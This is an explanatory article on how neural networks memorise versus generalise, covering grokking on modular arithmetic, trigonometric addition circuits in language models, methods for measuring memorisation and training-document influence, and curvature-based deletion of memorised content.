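Such long delays are typical only when the training set is barely large enough. With more data, the two accuracies rise roughly together. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set contained 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

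A model may fail to learn a rule even when one exists. The models memorised the training answers for x³ + xy² + y but never generalised, even with 95% of the table in the training set. Yet they did learn an operation that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even. Each run had a fixed number of steps, so a longer run might have succeeded on the first operation.

### Adding on a circle

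In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a model computes once it has generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model has roughly 226,000 weights. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, that is enough to store the full table about five times over, so lack of space did not force the model to find a rule.

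The model places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

The embeddings don't contain the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, and adding these does not add the angles. The model has to multiply them, following two identities from school trigonometry:

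cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. The output matrix then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single circle would leave little room for error. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The model uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbour gets about −2.

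The attention heads and the feedforward layer each do part of the multiplication. For 433 of the layer's 512 neurons, the response to the two inputs consists almost entirely of products of sines and cosines for a single circle. The neurons for each circle write only to that circle's part of the answer. The output matrix reads combinations of neurons that closely match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with 93 to 98% of the variance explained.

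Nanda and colleagues checked this by replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with values from their formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts corresponding to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%, so the rest of the neurons' activity was noise that slightly worsened the model's predictions.

Each neuron in this layer still has a key and a value, but its key matches a wave that runs across the whole table, and no neuron stores the answer to a particular sum. As noted earlier, a layer can have the form of a key-value memory and still compute a rule, and this one learned to do so in training.

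### How the stored answers fade

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five circles, they could track the stored answers and the rule separately during training. To see how much the model relied on stored answers, they removed the five circles from its output and measured the loss on the training pairs. To see how well the rule worked, they kept only the five circles and measured the loss.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model memorised the training pairs and did not use the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but removing the circles increasingly damaged the model's answers on the training pairs, so the model was already switching from stored answers to the rule. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the stored solution disappeared.

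*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay in generalising to noise from the memorised solution. Suppose the rule scores the right answer for an unseen pair 3 points above every other answer, but the weights that store other pairs add 5 points to a wrong one. The model then gets the pair wrong even though the rule already works. A model may therefore have learned a rule even if it does poorly on unseen cases.

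Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, seems to drive the change. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the circles need smaller weights, so weight decay favours them. Nanda and colleagues' models did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay in a run of a million steps, so weight decay isn't strictly necessary. But adding it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried.

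The result also depends on the training set-up. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies where different settings led to different circuits for the same task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The presence or absence of a long delay before test accuracy rises is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a model has found a rule.

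### Many narrow rules

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, with no sums held out for testing, so researchers mostly have to examine the models' internal computations to find out how they add.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on the four basic arithmetic operations. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Feedforward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for most of the model's performance on a given operation.

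Nikankin and colleagues interpret these neurons as keys and values, as Geva and colleagues did. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its value raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. A neuron that depends on only one of the numbers often writes information for later layers rather than possible answers.

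Several neurons can together pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, although they had chosen the types themselves. On the problems that a type should help with, disabling all its neurons lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The problems the model got wrong had more suitable neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of them. Together, though, these neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer.

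The paper places this mechanism between an algorithm and memorisation, but by the definition used here it is closer to generalisation. With numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 different subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron for that range stores nothing specific to any one of them. However, each neuron covers only part of the problem, and their combined outputs may not always give the right answer.

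Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found no sign of grokking. The final set of neurons built up gradually, and disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested. They started with the version saved at step 23,000, the first that was good at arithmetic, so the model could have relied on stored sums earlier.

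### Circles in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method in some of the same models. They tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

All three models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. Take 36 + 59. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where every number ending in 5 falls. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95.

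To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's vector with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. The researchers could not isolate how the feedforward layers produce the sum's helix, but they suspect the layers use trigonometric identities like those in the modular addition model. The helix of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, which has gated feedforward layers. For some other tasks, such as multiplying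 by 1.5, the helix left out information that GPT-J uses.

Feedforward and attention layers may divide the work differently in different models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that feedforward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the paper analysed a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition.

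The heuristics and the helix could largely be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that takes input from the circle with a period of 10 and fires only above a threshold will respond to sums with certain last digits. Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark as part of the helix. Their real disagreement is about whether the model assembles one representation of the whole sum before it answers. The evidence that it does is fairly good in GPT-J and weaker in Llama, and doesn't rule out other heuristics working alongside that representation.

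### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feedforward layers with a sparse transcoder that spans all the layers, and tracked how the transcoder's features affect one another.

When the model adds 36 and 59, some features respond to 36 exactly, some to any number near 36, and some to any number that ends in 6. Matching features respond to 59. The computation follows two paths. On one, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" leads to a total of about 92. On the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart.

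The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table, so the model does look up part of the answer. But the same entry applies to 100 different sums of numbers below 100, such as 36 + 59 and 16 + 89. A table of 100 such entries covers the last digit of all 10,000 sums, including any that never appeared in training.

The model also uses this entry when the text shows no addition. For example, when it predicts the year in a citation, the same feature can be active on the volume number. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, a sum of numbers that again end in 9 and 6.

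A stored entry can therefore generalise if its key is abstract enough. The entry for 6 and 9 is useful because earlier parts of the model have already reduced 36 to "ends in 6". By contrast, the edit that replaced dentists with lawyers for toothache apparently had a key too specific to match "tooth pain". Edits aimed at memorised content could also damage arithmetic if they remove entries like the one for 6 and 9.

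The features belong to the transcoder, which reproduces the original layers with about 22% error, and one feature can write to several layers. They are therefore not the keys and values of individual neurons. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last layers. This fits many partial rules better than a single procedure.

### How model size affects the outcome

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether models memorise whenever they have room to. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division, with moduli between 97 and 139, using half of the division table each time. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds.

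The smallest models failed to learn even the half of the data used for training. Larger ones learned the rule without delay, including some with enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. The delay appeared in all ten runs only above a certain size, where models fit the training data first and generalised later.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each size of model takes to generalise, and how long it takes to memorise a random dataset with the same amount of information. Larger models do both faster, but memorisation speeds up more. The memorisation time in epochs (passes through the data) was roughly

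12.1 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise data that would fill half of its capacity, but only about 37 if the data would fill a tenth. In a small model, the rule can therefore win simply because memorising is slow.

The size at which the two times are equal predicted the size at which consistent grokking begins, with a rank correlation of 0.988 over the ten clocks. The actual size was typically about 32% lower than the predicted one. The predicted and actual sizes are not fully independent, because the time to generalise comes from the same runs as the delay.

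A bigger clock has a bigger table, which takes longer to memorise. Song and Ye extrapolated from their measurements and predicted that no size of model would consistently grok with a clock of more than about 168 numbers. This was roughly right. Some model sizes still grokked consistently with 173, 181 and 191 numbers, but none of the sizes they tested did with 193, 197 or 199. Grokking still happened inconsistently on these larger clocks. With 199 numbers, 30 of the 190 runs generalised late.

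### How the variety of the data affects the outcome

The number of different tasks in the training data matters too. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains and varied the number of chains in the set. A Markov chain generates a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible items and its own table of probabilities.

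A model can predict the next item in two ways. It can count what followed the current item earlier in the sequence, or it can recognise which training chain the sequence comes from and use a stored table for that chain. The second method gives good predictions from a shorter sequence, but only the first works on chains the model has never seen.

| Number of training chains | What the model learned |
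|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognise the stored chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To count at first, and later to recognise the stored chains |
| Above about 7,000 | To count, apparently for good |

The lower limit depends on how fast the model learns to count compared with how fast it memorises. Learning to count takes about the same time for any number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more. Near the limit, otherwise identical runs either learned to count quickly or did not learn it at all. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the counting circuit, the limit roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second feedforward layer the identity of the current chain, the limit rose about tenfold. Slowing the counting circuit's learning didn't change the architecture, so capacity alone can't explain the lower limit.

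The upper limit seems to depend on capacity. The researchers estimated the limit by extrapolating from how long models with fewer chains took to start memorising. In a simplified version of the network, removing one hidden layer from the second feedforward block lowered the corresponding limit about tenfold.

The feedforward layers are essential to the stored solution. The first converts each pair of neighbouring items into a vector, and attention averages these vectors into a summary of the sequence. The second uses this summary and the current item to find the right probabilities. Replacing the summary with one from a different chain made the model predict according to that chain.

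This looks like a key-value lookup, with the chain and the current item as the key. But the simplified network could also predict unseen chains well when it had many training chains and a large enough summary. Its second feedforward layer then read the probabilities from the summary instead of retrieving stored ones. Similar architectures can therefore either store the cases or learn the rule, depending on how varied their training data are.

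With between 94 and 7,000 training chains, longer training replaced a general rule with memorised tables, the reverse of grokking. The likely reason for the difference is that in modular addition, where grokking occurs, the memorised and general solutions fit the training data about equally well, so weight decay can favour the one with smaller weights. With a limited number of chains, recognising the chain gives a lower training loss than counting, so training continues to favour memorisation as long as the model has the capacity for it.

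## How can memorisation be told from generalisation in a model's outputs?

In the experiments on modular addition, researchers could hold out test cases. This is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the internet, because almost any test question may already be in its training data in some form.

Suppose a language model is given "1, 2, 3, 4" and continues with "5, 6, 7, 8". The sequence is certainly in its training data, but a model that has learned to count would produce the same continuation. The correct output therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised or generalised. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" The model may have stored the 31 digits or calculated them.

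Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker has to memorise more, because the German speaker can guess many of the words. A good measure of memorisation should therefore subtract what the model could have guessed, which the most common test doesn't do.

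### Reproducing a text word for word

In verbatim extraction, researchers give a model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest exactly. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and public training data. It counted a sequence as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 when always choosing the most probable token. The test takes only one short run per sequence, but researchers need the training data to confirm a match.

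Most of the extracted sequences, such as Bible verses and software licences, had at least six copies in the training data. Others followed a simple template, for example "Go Go Go" or "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model can continue a template correctly even if the sequence was never in its training data, so these are false positives for memorisation. The rest were rarer sequences without an obvious template, and their share rose from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

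Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how far such completions depend on exact copies in the training data. They trained GPT-2-style models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token sequences that the model could complete when given the first half. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, there were about 152,000 such sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. Across the model sizes they tried, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

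The models may have learned this 40% of the texts from near-duplicates that the filter missed. Liu and colleagues found such near-duplicates in the original training data for every completed sequence they looked up. When they deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1% of the completions remained, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with another model, notes that many of the sequences the original model could complete were licences and other boilerplate.

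A model can store a text without seeing an intact copy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a text, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then completed the original exactly. Hopfield networks similarly recovered an archetype from noisy copies.

Extraction can also miss memorised texts. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a passage except one, where it gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. If it always chooses the most probable token, it fails the test every time, although it would produce the whole passage in 40% of random samples. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how likely the passage is to appear at least once in n samples. If a single sample succeeds with probability q, reaching an overall probability of p requires

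n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

samples, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows. If q is 1%, for example, 230 samples give a 90% chance of success. Researchers can calculate q by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, so they don't need to draw the samples.

The all-or-nothing test can also give different results when it is repeated. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reran it on sequences from a published list of texts that Pythia models had memorised, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Between 10 and 20% of the sequences failed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

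A simple control is to run the same test on text that was not in the training data. Morris and colleagues did this with models trained on deduplicated web text. As they enlarged the training set, the success rate on training text fell until it almost matched the rate on unseen text. They conclude that the remaining successes came from generalisation.

### Training with and without the text

Counterfactual memorisation extends Feldman's measure from labels to whole texts. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) scores a text by how much better, on average, models trained with it perform on it than models trained without it. A random password that occurs once scores high, while a counting sequence scores close to zero because a model learns to count from other examples.

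Researchers can avoid training two new models for every text by training many models on random subsets of the data and, for each text, comparing the models trained on it with those that weren't. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 models. The highest-scoring texts were mostly unusual, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and text in several languages.

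This test needs far too many models to be practical for the largest language models. Its scores are averages over many models, so they describe a training method rather than any one model. A text with many near-duplicates also scores low, because removing one copy makes little difference. This helps to find rare information that a model has stored, but the model may still have memorised a text that the copies share.

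Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter version, called contextual memorisation. When a text is left out of the training data, the model's loss on it usually falls as the model learns the language, then rises as the model memorises other texts. Suppose the loss falls to 0.5 and later rises to 0.8, while a model trained on the text has a loss of 0.4 at that later point. The ordinary comparison gives a reduction from 0.8 to 0.4, or 50%. Contextual memorisation compares 0.4 with the lowest loss, 0.5, which gives 20%. The ordinary figure is higher because it includes the rise in loss that came from memorising other texts.

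### Bits saved over a reference model

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. Any model that gives probabilities for text can also compress it, because a token with a probability of 1/8 needs only 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 needs only 1. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents what a model could know about a text from general patterns. They call the number of bits saved "unintended memorisation":

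bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

If a text takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 12 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 28 bits of it. A counting sequence might take about 1 bit with either model, so the result is about zero, although both models can reproduce the sequence. If the trained model needs 45 bits for a text and the reference needs 40, the result is zero, because the measure subtracts the bits needed by the better of the two models, which here is the reference.

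This test takes little compute once a reference model exists, since each text needs only one run through each model. It also works on a single trained model, without averaging over many. But the result depends on the reference. If the reference is bad at arithmetic, a calculated answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" looks memorised. If the reference has memorised the text, the test underestimates how much the trained model memorised. In the experiments on web text, the reference models had trained on a larger dataset that included the same texts, though a model trained on so much text probably memorises little of any one passage.

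### How much can a model memorise?

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits, and each string contains 704 bits.

With ordinary text, a model could save bits by learning grammar or common knowledge, and the researchers would have to estimate how much of the saving came from that. Random strings have no structure to learn except that all tokens are equally likely, so any further saving must come from storing the strings themselves. The researchers also know the exact reference for measuring savings, because they generated the data.

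The amount stored rose with the number of strings and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or around 36,000 complete strings. The overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models with 32-bit parameters averaged 3.83 bits per parameter, compared with 3.51 for 16-bit parameters, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

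The paper describes hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity estimate comes from the smaller ones, with about 100,000 to 20 million. Applying it to current language models is therefore a long extrapolation. The estimate also varies with the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li had measured about 2 bits per parameter with synthetic biographies, and Song and Ye got only about 0.78 when they applied a similar random-data test to their own small transformers.

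Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, using a stronger model as the reference. Unintended memorisation rose with the amount of training text until the data exceeded the model's capacity, and then fell. Near that point the loss on new text rose, then fell quickly with still more data, which is another case of double descent. They suggest that a model without room to store every text separately has to use what the texts have in common. They call this change "grokking", although it happens as the dataset grows rather than late in a training run.

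Part of the fall in unintended memorisation comes from the choice of reference model. Suppose a small model needs 50 bits to encode a text if it hasn't been trained on it, and 42 if it has. If the stronger reference model needs 40, the measured unintended memorisation is zero, even though training on the text saved 8 bits. Morris and colleagues note that, on large datasets, their models became worse than the reference on average. The fall therefore shows that the models held less information that the reference lacked. It is weaker evidence that they had stopped storing particular texts.

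Morris and colleagues used the larger models to test a prediction about membership inference, which uses a model's loss to judge whether a text was in its training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 at three dataset sizes, where random guessing scores 0.5. The actual scores were about 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Modern language models train on so much text that this method should fail for an average passage.

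Some passages are far from average, though. In a model with 20 million parameters, the most memorised texts had the rarest words, and 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. Experiments on counterfactual memorisation also found many multilingual texts, so the two methods seem to agree fairly well on extreme cases.

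### Rewording or altering a task

Researchers can also test a model on a problem after rewording it or changing its numbers. Suppose a question asks for the speed of a train that covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes. The answer is 80 kilometres per hour. If researchers change the distance to 90 kilometres, the right answer becomes 120, but a model that has only stored the original answer may still output 80.

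These tests need no access to the model's weights or training data and are easy to run, although somebody has to write the new versions and check the answers. Rewording a question mainly shows how much a stored answer depends on particular words. The edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for toothache failed this kind of test when the question mentioned "tooth pain". But passing doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that correctly names the capital of France however the question is phrased has still memorised the answer.

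Altered problems are stronger evidence, because the memorised answer to the original problem is now wrong. They work only if a rule gives the new answer, so they can't be used to test arbitrary facts such as which sport an athlete plays.

A drop in accuracy on altered problems can also be mistaken for evidence of memorisation. The new numbers may be harder, or the model may use narrow rules that cover the original problem but not the new one. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing accuracy on the altered problems with accuracy on fresh problems of the same difficulty.

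A high score can also mislead, because questions that look new may have appeared in the model's training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how leaked test questions make it hard to distinguish reasoning from recall. Searching the training data for phrases shared with the test will not find every leak. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that reworded test questions in the training data can affect scores without being caught by such searches.

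### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis and colleagues avoided the problem of finding new questions by asking which training documents an answer depends on. They used influence functions, which estimate how the log-probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. The estimate is

−g·H⁻¹d

where g is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, d is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Like the kernel in Domingos's theorem, this compares how the answer and the training example depend on the same weights. Ruis and colleagues included only the weights of the feedforward layers, which makes their results particularly relevant to the memory interpretation.

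The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain, while the reasoning questions required doing short calculations, finding the slopes of lines or solving simple equations. They then looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents.

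| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues found that the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500 for influence. The influential documents often showed a method instead. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

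Documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type, while most factual questions depended on different documents. On average, an individual document had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, relative to how much information the answer contained. We would expect both results if the models memorise facts from particular documents and learn methods from many examples.

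The evidence has some gaps. Ranking all the training data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. The models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, though the researchers think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. In the larger model, the top documents also accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, contrary to what one might expect. Influence functions are also approximations, but when the researchers removed influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained, accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples.

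### When memorisation develops during training

Two studies from September 2026 tracked memorisation during training. Eichin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia, mainly the 1-billion-parameter model. They compared sequences that the final model could reproduce by the 32-token test with sequences that it could not reproduce but that had similar numbers of copies in the training data. Some of the reproduced sequences had more than five copies and others had fewer.

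The loss on the frequent memorised sequences diverged from the loss on the comparison groups by step 256, and the loss on the rare ones did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations, almost twice the share in the comparison groups. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation develops alongside basic generalisation, or even before it.

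This conclusion seems too strong for the rare sequences. If a sequence appears five times at random points in training, the chance that at least one of these falls in the first 1% of training is about 5%. Most of the rare sequences had therefore probably not appeared by step 1,000, so they must have been easier to predict for some other reason, perhaps because they resembled other texts. Since the researchers chose the sequences by extraction, some of those they call memorised may just be predictable.

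Eichin and colleagues also explain why many texts need repetition. They found that training on other data tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent sequences, especially in the lower layers, so the model had to see them again. This happened much less with the rare sequences. For both groups, the changes that helped the model predict a sequence were mostly in the feedforward layers.

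Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, using small transformers and synthetic grammars. In one grammar, each string has a token from each of five categories in a fixed order, plus a token from a sixth category at either end. Each category has ten tokens. The researchers trained the models on half of the 100,000 possible combinations of the five ordered tokens and tested them on some of the others.

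A model that has learned nothing needs 35.44 bits to encode a string. One that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.93, because the grammar allows 2 million strings. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for its training strings, it must also have stored information about which combinations were in the training data. That information can reduce the average by at most one more bit per string, since the training data contained half of the combinations.

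In models of all three sizes, the bits needed for training strings and for new strings first fell together towards 20.93. The smallest model stayed close to this value. The two larger models generalised first and then memorised, with the bits later falling below 20.93 for training strings and rising for new ones.

Wang and colleagues tested interpolation directly with another grammar, in which tokens from category M always came before tokens from N, and tokens from P before tokens from Q. They gave the models artificial embeddings on the line between the centres of M and P. Early in training, the predictions changed smoothly from N to Q along this line. Much later, the largest model no longer predicted N even at the centre of M, although it still mostly did so after real M tokens. So whether a model gives sensible outputs for inputs between its stored items can depend on how long it has trained.

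Wang and colleagues contrast their results with the claim by Morris and colleagues that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise. The two findings are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because Morris and colleagues mostly compared models at the end of long training on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed models over time. A model trained on a small dataset could generalise early and still end up memorising. The grammars were also very simple, and the models were trained without weight decay. In modular addition, weight decay helped a rule to replace stored answers.

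### Where the tests disagree

The tests can give different results for the same text because they compare the model with different things. The table shows the results we would expect for three examples.

| Text | Verbatim extraction | Training with and without it | Bits saved over a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 to 100 | Succeeds | Almost no difference | About zero |
| A licence with thousands of copies | Succeeds | Almost no difference if one copy is missing | About zero if the reference also knows the licence |
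| A random ten-digit phone number that appears once and that the model gives in 1% of samples | Usually fails | Large difference | About 27 |

A reference model needs about 33 bits to encode the phone number, and the trained model needs fewer than 7. A single extraction attempt would usually fail to produce the number, even though the trained model is 100 million times more likely to produce it than a random guess is. The result for the licence depends on what counts as one example. If researchers removed every copy and near-copy from the training data, the model would presumably lose most of its ability to reproduce the licence.

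Ghosh and colleagues found such disagreements when they trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and compared three that occurred with different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent string was memorised at epoch 6 and the others at epochs 10 and 12. When they compared training with and without each string, the order reversed. The most frequent string shared more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so the model could predict it well even without training on it, and training on it took longer to improve that prediction.

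The two measures also gave opposite results for the effect of more training data. With more data, the models predicted new strings better and more training strings fell below the fixed threshold, so memorisation seemed to increase. It decreased when measured against models that had not trained on the same strings. By this comparison, some strings were still memorised when the model was at its best on new strings, which fits Feldman's argument that good predictions can require memorisation. In a language with little repetition, nearly all strings counted as memorised at that point, while none did under the fixed threshold. However, Ghosh and colleagues counted a string as memorised if training on it gave any advantage at all, so the model may have stored very little of many of these strings.

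## Can memorised content be separated from general ability in the weights?

If a model stored memorised texts in separate weights, researchers could delete those weights without harming its other abilities. Trying this tests whether memorisation and generalisation use the same weights, which researchers can't tell from the model's outputs alone. Deletion could also remove private or copyrighted text that models sometimes reproduce.

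Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised content from general ability by sorting the components of feedforward weights by loss curvature.

### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For a single weight, a small move of δ raises the loss by about hδ²/2, where h is the curvature. A move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if h is 100, but only 0.0005 if h is 0.1. When billions of weights move together, the curvature depends on the direction of the move and ranges from sharp to almost flat.

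To remove memorised content, Merullo and colleagues delete the directions in weight space where the loss is flattest. Earlier studies, however, found that the loss on a memorised example tends to be sharp, which might suggest that memorised content lies in the sharpest directions. Such sharpness makes sense, because a model that recites a phone number depends on precise weights, and a small change can make it produce a different digit.

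A direction in the weights that stores a memorised text can be sharp on that text but flat when its curvature is averaged over a large amount of text. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 texts, each through its own direction. Each direction has a curvature of 100 for its own text and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar may have a curvature of only 1, but if it has this curvature for every text, its average is also 1. The direction for a memorised text is then 100 times sharper than the grammar direction on that text, but ten times flatter on average.

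### Deleting the flattest directions

Storing the exact curvature would take a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. Suppose a weight matrix receives the input x, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One can change the matrix so that it detects one more direction r in its input and writes a little more of a direction s to its output. This changes the loss in proportion to (x·r)(g·s), and the curvature is roughly the average square of this product. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, which gives

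curvature ≈ average of (x·r)² × average of (g·s)²

A direction is therefore flat if few inputs contain much of r, or if writing s rarely affects the prediction.

The researchers calculated these averages from about 20 million tokens. They then rewrote each weight matrix as a weighted sum of pairs of input and output directions, kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. For example, if the averages are 4 and 1 for two input directions and 3 and 1 for two output directions, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first pair makes up 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three.

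In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the edit changes the key and gate matrices in three of the 32 feedforward layers. It therefore changes when neurons respond but leaves their value vectors unchanged.

Even before the edit, memorised and ordinary text produced somewhat different activity along the input directions. At layer 22, activity along the flattest half of the directions was 23% higher on memorised text, and activity along the sharpest tenth was 26% higher on ordinary text. Both kinds of text produce activity in both groups, so they differ only in degree.

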